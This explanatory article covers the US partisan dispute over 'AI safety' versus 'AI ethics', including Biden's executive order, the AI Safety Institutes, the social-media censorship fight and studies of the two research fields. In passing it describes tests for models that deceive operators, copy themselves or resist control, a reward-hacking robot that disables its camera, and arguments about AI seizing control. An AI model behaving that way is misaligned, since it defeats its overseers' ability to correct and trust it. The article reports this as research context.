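# "AI safety", "AI ethics" and the charge of censorship: the political dispute over the terms and aims of AI risk research

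## The research fields, the government bodies and the dispute in outline

AI safety and AI ethics are overlapping fields of research on the harms that artificial intelligence can cause. Since 2023 their names have become a matter of party politics, especially in the United States. Some American conservatives, including advisers to President Donald Trump, say that people who talk about "safety" and "fairness" in AI really want to control speech. Many researchers reject the charge, but they disagree among themselves about what the two names should cover. The dispute has roots in earlier fights over how social media companies police their users' posts, and it takes several of its catchwords from them.

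### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Some people use the term for all kinds of harm, while others use it mainly for accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced systems. Researchers who use it in the narrower sense often study existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a typical project, in which testers check whether an advanced model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when they try to intervene. A year later the institute reported that it was running evaluations to measure potentially dangerous capabilities, and gave cyber attacks and resistance to human control as examples.

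AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, much of it on systems already in use. It includes one project the British government had in mind, techniques for finding bias in training data. If an employer's records show it mostly hiring men, a model trained on them may learn to prefer men. This would be algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified differences in how an automated system treats people based on race, sex or membership of another protected group. An analyst who examines the records before training can catch the skew. Companies and governments often group AI ethics work under "responsible AI", a broad term for building and using AI with care.

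Both projects come from a single government paper with "safety" in its title. Officials in 2023 mixed the two fields, especially in Washington.

### Biden's order and the new institutes

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It opens with eight principles, which cover safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Under safety, he called for AI systems to be tested before they are used, and named pressing dangers in areas including biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Under civil rights, he promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice".

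The order's reporting duties fell on the developers of the most powerful models. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". That means a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Companies had to report three things:

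- their training plans and the protections around them
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, a structured attempt to find a system's flaws

Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take just under twelve days to reach the general threshold for models. Companies had to disclose information but needed no licence to release a model, and the reporting rules did not prescribe or restrict its output.

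Still, the text mixes the fields throughout. Its definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws to look for, and its opening paragraph lists disinformation alongside fraud, discrimination and bias. A reader who already distrusted official talk of disinformation could object to that list.

Biden gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. It also had to extend its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the main examples.

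To carry this out, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the signing and housed it in NIST. The institute was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "address known impacts". Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary from the same day, also lists "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" among the tasks. So the American institute, like the British one, began with some AI ethics in its brief.

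The institute's stated plans soon leaned towards advanced models, which it intended to test itself. In May 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set it three goals. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, these were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and coordination around it. National security was already prominent in the institute's work before Trump returned to office. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* states that the members would test models for dangers in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

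The institute also had a consortium of outside organisations, which launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups and state and local governments. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* describes their job as helping to develop guidelines for red-teaming, evaluating capabilities, managing risk and watermarking (marking AI-made content so that people can identify it). NIST later put the founding membership at more than 280.

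Britain's institute dates from the same month as the American one, and it was a Conservative government, under Rishi Sunak, that created it. The UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The tests were to cover four areas:

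- abilities useful to criminals and attackers
- effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control

Ministers justified the expense partly by pointing out that most evaluation of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. They conceded that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarising". The institute had no power to regulate, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

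### Content moderation and the charge of censorship

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, labels, shows to fewer people or leaves alone. The people who write and enforce the rules usually work on "trust and safety" teams. Facebook expanded this work quickly after the 2016 presidential election, when critics blamed the company for spreading false stories and failing to stop a Russian influence campaign. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the company hired 40,000 moderators, built technology to flag harmful posts for review, and became the world's leading funder of outside fact-checkers.

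Much trust and safety work is not obviously political. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes staff setting up age checks and building systems that detect adults grooming children. Mike Masnick, in *trust & safety*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, claims that nearly all of the work has nothing to do with removing content. Masnick is a combative defender of the profession, and his claim sets aside content removal, the part of the work that caused the dispute.

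That part concerned elections and Covid, and this outline of it comes from the record in the US Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In 2020 the platforms announced that they would act against false or misleading posts about the pandemic, and they applied similar rules during the election season. Federal officials spoke with them regularly. White House staff urged them, in public and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, flagged example posts. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, discussed election misinformation with them before the 2020 vote, when Trump was still president, and again before the 2022 midterms.

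Many conservatives saw this as political censorship. Someone had to decide what was false on questions the parties were fighting over, and the officials urging stricter enforcement often belonged to a government whose policies the posts attacked. Such informal pressure is called jawboning. Missouri and Louisiana sued, along with five social media users whose posts platforms had restricted: three doctors, a healthcare activist and the owner of a news website. A congressional staff report, described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), accused the White House of coercing the companies.

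A federal appeals court agreed with the plaintiffs that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that a particular official's pressure had led a particular platform to restrict a particular plaintiff, or that this was likely to happen again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, accepted that the government had "played a role in at least some" moderation choices. The majority also found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' Covid posts before the contacts in question started. Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that MTSU's *Murthy v. Missouri* summarises, wrote that senior officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook".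 The Court did not decide whether any official had broken the law, so neither side can fairly claim the ruling as a verdict on the censorship charge.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, joined the critics in January 2025, when he announced looser rules on topics such as immigration and gender. He called the fact-checkers "too politically biased", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. David Evan Harris (2024), who had worked at Meta on both election interference and responsible AI, had told a Senate committee in September 2024 that neither team still existed. Careers like his give critics a reason to connect content moderation with AI ethics, though a single career is thin evidence about a whole field.

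### What the First Amendment covers

The free speech clause of the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies. The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), available at FindLaw, after a private nonprofit that ran public-access television channels suspended two film producers. The producers argued that the nonprofit counted as an arm of government because New York City had chosen it to run the channels and the state regulated it heavily. Five justices, all Republican appointees, disagreed and held that a private body that hosts other people's speech may choose what to host, even if the government licenses or closely regulates it, except in a few limited circumstances. In 2024 the Court recognised platforms' moderation decisions as protected speech, as JD Supra's *Online Speech Showdown* explains.

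Officials may not get around the rule by coercing a company into suppressing speech for them, as the Court warned in another 2024 case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. A platform that removes a post on its own judgment therefore breaks no constitutional rule, but an official who threatens it into doing so may well break one. In everyday usage, "censorship" has a looser meaning. Zuckerberg used the word for mistakes by Meta's own moderators, while Masnick holds that only the government, or someone acting at its behest, can censor protected expression. Speakers on the two sides of the AI dispute often differ over the word in the same way.

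### From social media to AI

The comparison became explicit in September 2026, when David Sacks attacked a plan to place outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, inside AI companies to test their models or safeguards. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* identifies Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, Sacks (2026) said the evaluators would become a new censorship layer and described them as agents of effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with given resources that has funded and staffed much research on existential risk from AI. Three days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made the same comparison.

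### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: the Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- November 2023: the British government presents its plan for the UK AI Safety Institute to Parliament.
- February 2024: the US institute's consortium starts with more than 200 members.
- 1 May 2024: the House Judiciary Committee releases its report on White House pressure on platforms.
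- May 2024: Raimondo publishes the US institute's strategic vision.
- 26 June 2024: the Supreme Court decides *Murthy v. Missouri* on standing.
- 20 November 2024: the US institute announces its national security taskforce.
- January 2025: Zuckerberg announces looser moderation at Meta.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.
- January 2025: Trump orders a review of all actions taken under Biden's order, in a text that the Federal Register (2025) carries.
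- February 2025: the UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST.
- 2025: the State Department announces that it will deny visas to people who have worked in content moderation or fact-checking, as Masnick recounts.
- March 2026: the Justice Department settles the *Murthy* case with a decree that, by MTSU's account, bars three health and security agencies from threatening platforms over content.
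- 29 May 2026: NIST announces that the consortium is now the NIST AI Consortium.
- July 2026: a federal judge temporarily blocks the visa policy, as Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports.
- 18 September 2026: Sacks calls the plan for outside evaluators "Trust & Safety 2.0".
- 21 September 2026: the Foundation for Freedom Online likens the AI safety field to the "censorship industry".

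## What "AI safety" and "AI ethics" mean, and why researchers disagree

Researchers had argued for years about whether "AI safety" should have its broad or narrow meaning by the time Sacks compared AI evaluators to content moderators in September 2026. The choice influences which projects a safety funder will consider and which experts a government invites to a meeting about AI safety.

### How "AI safety" widened

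AI safety research grew out of a worry about human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could turn out so well or so badly that research on controlling it had to come first. Yudkowsky holds that such a machine, if built with current methods, would be impossible to control and would kill everyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, quote a similar warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field. The institute wrote that if the task people give an AI system leaves out part of what they want, the system will probably end up with incentives that "catastrophically conflict" with their wishes.

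Around 2015, people in this community began using "AI safety" for a broader set of problems, including ordinary ones such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. David Krueger, a longtime member who later became a founding research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, describes this as an effort to make research on existential risk look legitimate.

The best-known product of those years is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and five colleagues. They wrote about "unintended and harmful behavior" in badly designed real systems, and they picked out five problems. A cleaning robot, their own example, makes these easy to picture:

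- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: its owner cannot check every decision, and it has to learn from occasional feedback what to throw away.
- Safe exploration: it may try out new ways of mopping, but it must not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
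- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

A robot can go wrong in these ways without superhuman intelligence, but Roytburg and Miller connect several of the problems to the older fears. They link side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and sacrifices everything else to the task. They link scalable oversight to the problem of supervising a machine smarter than its supervisors. Readers who cared only about extinction and readers who cared only about faulty robots could both find their work on the list. That fits Krueger's account but does not prove it. Krueger is one participant looking back, and researchers had another good reason to start with small problems, since they could run experiments on them.

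The wider meaning only partly caught on. Krueger recalls that the British institute's other research director was happy with the title "AI safety researcher" but did not claim to work on existential safety. Researchers who wanted to restore the narrow meaning tried new labels, such as "AI existential safety" and "AI alignment". "AI alignment" at first meant stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflicted with those of its makers or humanity.

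When governments adopted the word in 2023, both meanings were still in use, as the British institute's mixed list of tests shows. The American institute wrote in 2024 that it existed to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", which covers any kind of risk but only advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a section on bias and another on loss of control. Roytburg and Miller still fault it for largely neglecting bias and fairness.

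### The Safety Conception

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad meaning of "AI safety". Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size and timing of the harm do not matter, nor does the researcher's method. Work on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation, privacy and lost jobs therefore counts as AI safety research just as much as work on AI-assisted terrorism or on systems that resist control.

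The two philosophers expect most safety researchers to agree with this definition, but complain that these researchers do not apply it. Philosophers distinguish the "manifest" concept, which people believe they are using, from the "operative" one, which determines when they use the word. These two think the operative concept of AI safety is often much narrower, and they offer quotations as evidence. One group of prominent researchers defined "the AI safety problem" in 2024 as the threat that advanced systems might cause human extinction or permanently disempower people. Another influential paper promised an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Wikipedia's article opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

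Harding and Kirk-Giannini's quotations show that the usage exists, but they did not measure how common it is. They have some support from Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who studied the safety community and found its members generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, provides a further example from outside their collection. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he describes the field as characterised mainly by a focus on existential risk.

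Harding and Kirk-Giannini have weaker evidence than they suggest for the other half of their claim, that researchers accept the broad definition in principle. They cite definitions from Amodei and his colleagues and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, but both are about *unintended* behaviour. A propagandist who uses a chatbot to write false news stories gets the behaviour he intended. On a strict reading, neither definition covers this case, though the Safety Conception does.

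The two philosophers also reject a second narrow usage, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Engineers in that discipline identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and work to reduce them. Much technical AI research fits this description, but proposals to license large models and Bostrom's philosophical arguments do not, so the definition would exclude some of the field's founding work.

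Their positive argument starts from the premise that a good concept of AI safety should explain what unites the existing research and help to reduce harm. On the first requirement, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special tie to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in the text it learned from, and a definition of safety that covers only the bomb instructions obscures this common cause.

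Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only work on future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community will prevent the most harm. They add that a narrow definition of "AI safety" is convenient for companies, which can then talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell.

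Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety covers a good deal of AI ethics, but it is not so broad as to be trivial. It leaves out much of the field because they place questions of justice and legitimacy largely outside safety. Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. A researcher who checks whether the software wrongly turns down more women than men is trying to reduce harm, so the work counts as AI safety. A colleague who designs a way for rejected applicants to learn the reasons and appeal is working mainly on justice for people the system has already failed, which falls largely outside the definition. So does the question of whether a bank should be allowed to leave such decisions to a machine, because it concerns legitimate power.

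The comparison of the three communities is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the winning community ranks its projects by merit, but real researchers do not know the merits. They disagree about the probability that AI will kill everyone, which some put near zero and others put high enough to outweigh every other concern. A related worry is that catastrophic risks would lose their priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it would not. The reply is fair, but researchers who now argue about what counts as safety would then argue about what deserves the money. Specialisation is also not always wasteful, since giving cancer its own department does not reduce the number of lives cardiologists save.

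Harding and Kirk-Giannini's stronger argument is the one about hate speech and bombs. If the two groups of researchers keep meeting the same problems, separate conferences and teams waste effort, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Researchers can measure how much the work actually overlaps.

### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from other researchers who study AI's harms to society. They objected that the letter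 focused on speculative dangers and overlooked damage the industry was already doing.

The mildest version of the complaint is about scarce attention and money. Someone who spends an hour briefing a senator on rogue superintelligence can't spend that hour on the facial recognition systems police use today. Häggström collects examples, including the remark that existential risk "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" and a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

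A sharper version of the argument, made by Bristow and colleagues, is that talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps attract investors and recruits. It also lets an executive call for regulation of some future system while the company avoids awkward questions about copyright, privacy and pay. A company can profit from a true warning, so these benefits don't show whether the danger is real. A few critics go further and say that people raise the alarm in order to distract. Häggström calls these claims conspiracy theories.

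Safety researchers, in turn, complain that their opponents dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI with words like "fearmongering" rather than sound arguments. Some think that fixing today's algorithms while ignoring that risk is pointless.

Häggström set out to describe two camps that accuse each other equally, but concluded that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He bases this on his reading and on conversations with safety researchers, who rarely complain to him about the work of ethicists. Bristow and colleagues, however, report that people on the safety side have played down the risks that ethics researchers identify and dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or mere arguments about status. The safety side also has more money and better access to officials, so it has less need to ask anyone to be quiet.

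Häggström points out that the charge assumes a fixed amount of attention, so that more for one field means less for the other. But total attention might grow. News about extinction could make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, and some of the new interest could reach AI ethics. He cites two early attempts to test this. Erich Grunewald (2023) tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after the open letter and found that they rose substantially over the rest of that year. But GPT-4 had come out that spring, so interest in all AI topics might have risen anyway. Daniel Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment in which people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

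The largest test came later, when Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments on how people react to warnings of catastrophe for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes gave the sample as 10,800 in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Participants cared more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction, and according to the University of Zurich, they remained aware of present threats even after the apocalyptic warnings. Hoes referred to the existential worries as "sci-fi doom", so sympathy for the safety side is unlikely to explain the result.

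The evidence on public opinion, then, is against the distraction charge. But much of the complaint from the critics whom Bristow and colleagues describe is that the safety side has been better at recruiting students, getting sympathetic people into influential posts and shaping what governments do. An experiment on members of the public cannot show whether safety advocates are taking up officials' limited time at the expense of ethics advocates. Grunewald's proxies for resources are more relevant, but they cover less than a year.

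A disagreement about facts underlies all of this. Häggström argues for taking extinction seriously on the grounds that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, that they may do so fairly soon, and that the machine may pursue ends that conflict with human welfare unless they take great care over its goals. Meredith Whittaker, whom he counts among the AI ethicists, calls the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, every grant for such research is wasted, even if it takes no money from other work, but if he is right, calling the subject a distraction is a dangerous mistake. Bristow and colleagues likewise name the likelihood of out-of-control AI as arguably one of the root differences, from which disputes over urgency, money and good faith follow.

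They add that the two fields also differ in values, and that this difference would remain even if everyone agreed on how likely a catastrophe is. Safety research tends towards utilitarian thinking, which counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of people not yet born. AI ethics leans towards views that put the worst-off first. Someone with that view can accept that there is a real chance of catastrophe and still want to start with people being harmed now, such as a defendant jailed because of a biased algorithm.

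Häggström also suggests that some ethicists see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. It is also the least useful, since an opponent could as easily speculate about why well-paid engineers prefer to worry about superintelligence. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has done more or less that. Bristow and colleagues quote her view that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

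### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

Two reporters had asked about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop later carried, Bender replied that the word was ahistorical because the two had never been a single field.

The history supports Bender here. Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that gained momentum as working systems began to do visible, documented harm. Safety research came from arguments about machines that did not yet exist. The two groups read different books and mostly did not know each other.

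Fields with separate origins may still belong together. Biochemistry, for example, joined two subjects that had not split from each other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal toFields depends only on an overlap in their current work. Bender's wider view makes compromise harder. In the article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near at hand. If that is right, "harms from AI systems" is a poor way to define any field, whether it is called safety or ethics.

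Bristow and colleagues have a different objection to the two-camp story. They think it leaves out most people, such as security professionals, open-source programmers and researchers in poorer countries. They also think the labels are inaccurate. "Ethics" is misleading because effective altruism, which inspired much of the safety camp, is itself a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that someone arrested because of a biased system has not faced a safety problem. The usual alternatives, "short-term" and "long-term", are also inaccurate, because discrimination will be around for a long time and many safety researchers expect their problem to arrive within a few years.

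### What researchers publish and with whom

Two studies have tried to measure the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what each side writes about in 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers gathered by July 2025. The ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier collection and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and labelled each paper with up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

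The ethics papers deal most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic output, while the safety papers most often concern badly designed or badly measured systems, with risks such as poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks. The safety papers also discuss catastrophe, but less often. This fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's remark that most technical safety work has no special connection to extinction. The choice of sources affects the result, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included groups that work on robots and left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing about catastrophe.

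Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields often want different things from the same subject. Both try to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but ethics researchers tend to want an explanation that helps people hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to find the fault before the system fails. Their methods also differ. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing a study, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers read the reasoning that some models write out before answering, to catch bad behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that did this.

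They also used software to turn each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. The two sets of papers have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The pair warn that AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform, may be partly responsible.

Some of the overlap may come from the method. A single reader labeled the papers without opening them, and sorted them into "ethics" or "safety" according to where they came from. If a safety researcher presents a paper on jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) at an ethics conference, it counts as an ethics paper on a safety topic. Still, such a paper is evidence of some contact between the two fields.

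Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two sides deal with each other:

- Radical confrontation: one side tries to discredit the other, often on social media.
- Disengagement: researchers decline to discuss the dispute and say that they would rather get on with technical work.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: both sides attend the same conference and sit on separate panels.
- Critical bridging: they work together on shared problems and openly map the disagreements that remain.

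The pair recommend bridging. Their data show shared problems to work on, but cannot show that bridging gets better results than the other three approaches. They also acknowledge a case for confrontation when a compromise would mainly give companies respectable cover.

Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. When tested on papers they had labelled by hand, the search wrongly accepted 41.3% of the papers it should have rejected for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90% of them. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two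 who had written together.

Roytburg and Miller's headline figure is that 83.1% of the collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. This partly results from how they labelled authors. By the rule they describe, an author counts as purely "safety" only if none of the author's papers matches an ethics keyword, and vice versa for "ethics". A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can therefore never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them a "mixed" author. Roytburg and Miller tested the figure by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks this built-in connection, so the real labels were bound to produce a higher figure.

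Their second network, which links papers that share an author, avoids the problem. In it, 71.2% of links connect papers from the same camp, compared with the roughly 41% expected if authors had ignored topic, given the number of papers of each kind. Authors therefore tend to stay in their own area, as specialists normally do. The study does not make the same comparison for other pairs of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, so it does not show whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

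The remaining results are milder than the word "schism", which Roytburg and Miller use freely. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of five collaborations or fewer would connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One safety author and one ethics author | 16.9% | 33.8% |

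An ethics author was thus slightly easier to connect to a safety author than to another ethics author. At seven steps, the gap between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a camp was one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the network depends on a few people, with the best-connected 5% of authors lying on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps. The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the network as a whole rather than the division between the camps.

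Of the 4,564 regular authors, 2,328 (51%) were "mixed", meaning they used both vocabularies. Keywords probably exaggerate this share, because the safety list contains words as common as "testing" and "validation". Even so, the field does not look split into two hostile camps.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area. Respondents from different disciplines broadly agreed on the seriousness of the four risks they were asked to rate. They rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks, but regarded only biased decisions as a present problem. They disagreed most clearly about methods. Technical researchers saw less value in studies with human participants and collaborated least with other disciplines.

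This result is less hopeful than it would be if the sample were more typical. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the two fields together. People who want nothing to do with the other side are unlikely to attend. Even in this sample, one governance researcher felt the old imbalance and told them that "the safety groups have money and presence".

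### How this quarrel differs from the partisan one

The researchers disagree about which harms deserve attention first, but they largely agree that AI companies need more scrutiny. Bristow and colleagues write that both sides think technology firms usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same policies. The partisan critics object to the scrutiny, or at least to the people who would carry it out. Sacks does not want officials to spend their time on either existential risk or discrimination, whereas an ethics researcher who objects to the attention given to existential risk wants officials to work on discrimination instead.

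Häggström adds a third group alongside safety and ethics: the accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose main fear is that caution and regulation will slow AI down. Each of the three possible alliances has had supporters. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against the view that AI threatens human existence. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the safety movement, groups safety researchers with the accelerationists because both have roots in the same futurist movements and, in Torres's view, both ultimately want superintelligence. Häggström thinks ethics and safety are natural allies against the accelerationists.

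The partisan dispute has come closest to grouping the two fields as Häggström does, although they did not choose to be allies. Critics on the right tend to treat them as one. Krueger complains that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" in order to dismiss it. He concedes that researchers made this easier, because early safety work on language models gave a lot of attention to racial and gender bias.

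Effective altruism has critics on both sides. From the ethics side, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attack it as one of several linked ideologies that favour a distant future over people suffering now. Their complaint that its followers care too little about bias and misinformation is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, which is that they are would-be censors who would use their position in AI companies to control what models may say.

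In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues warned that "culture wars and partisan politics" might hijack the debate, though they noted that the argument about uncontrollable AI still had people from the left and the right on each side. They worried that each party would adopt one of the two camps. The debate did become partisan, as they warned, but the critics in Washington have mostly ignored the distinction between the camps.

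The choice of definition affects how much of their criticism applies. Under the Safety Conception, research on misinformation is AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety work generally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that researchers can tell when it has happened. Few people would dispute either assumption about a chemical weapon, but they do dispute both about a post on vaccines or an election. A conservative who believes that the moderators did the harm can accept the definition and still want the research stopped.

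## The argument that AI safety work is censorship

In December 2024 Republican staff on a House subcommittee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on the Biden administration's dealings with AI companies. The subcommittee had spent much of the previous two years on officials' contacts with social media platforms, and its staff thought the same thing was happening again with AI. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, sat on the subcommittee. Her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026) says the report concluded that the administration was paying for AI censorship tools and coercing developers to suppress content, and that some policymakers wanted to import the European Union's AI rules.

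### AI that polices speech and AI that withholds it

The staff conflated two dangers that should be considered separately. One is that officials and platforms will use AI to police what people post. At the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Jim Jordan, warned of software that could censor "in real time and at scale". Representative Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, said the main obstacle to moderation on big platforms was the amount of data. He expected AI to overcome that obstacle and eventually to stop people from posting on certain topics at all, whereas moderators now take posts down afterwards. The main evidence for this danger was a group of National Science Foundation grants for tools that detect misinformation.

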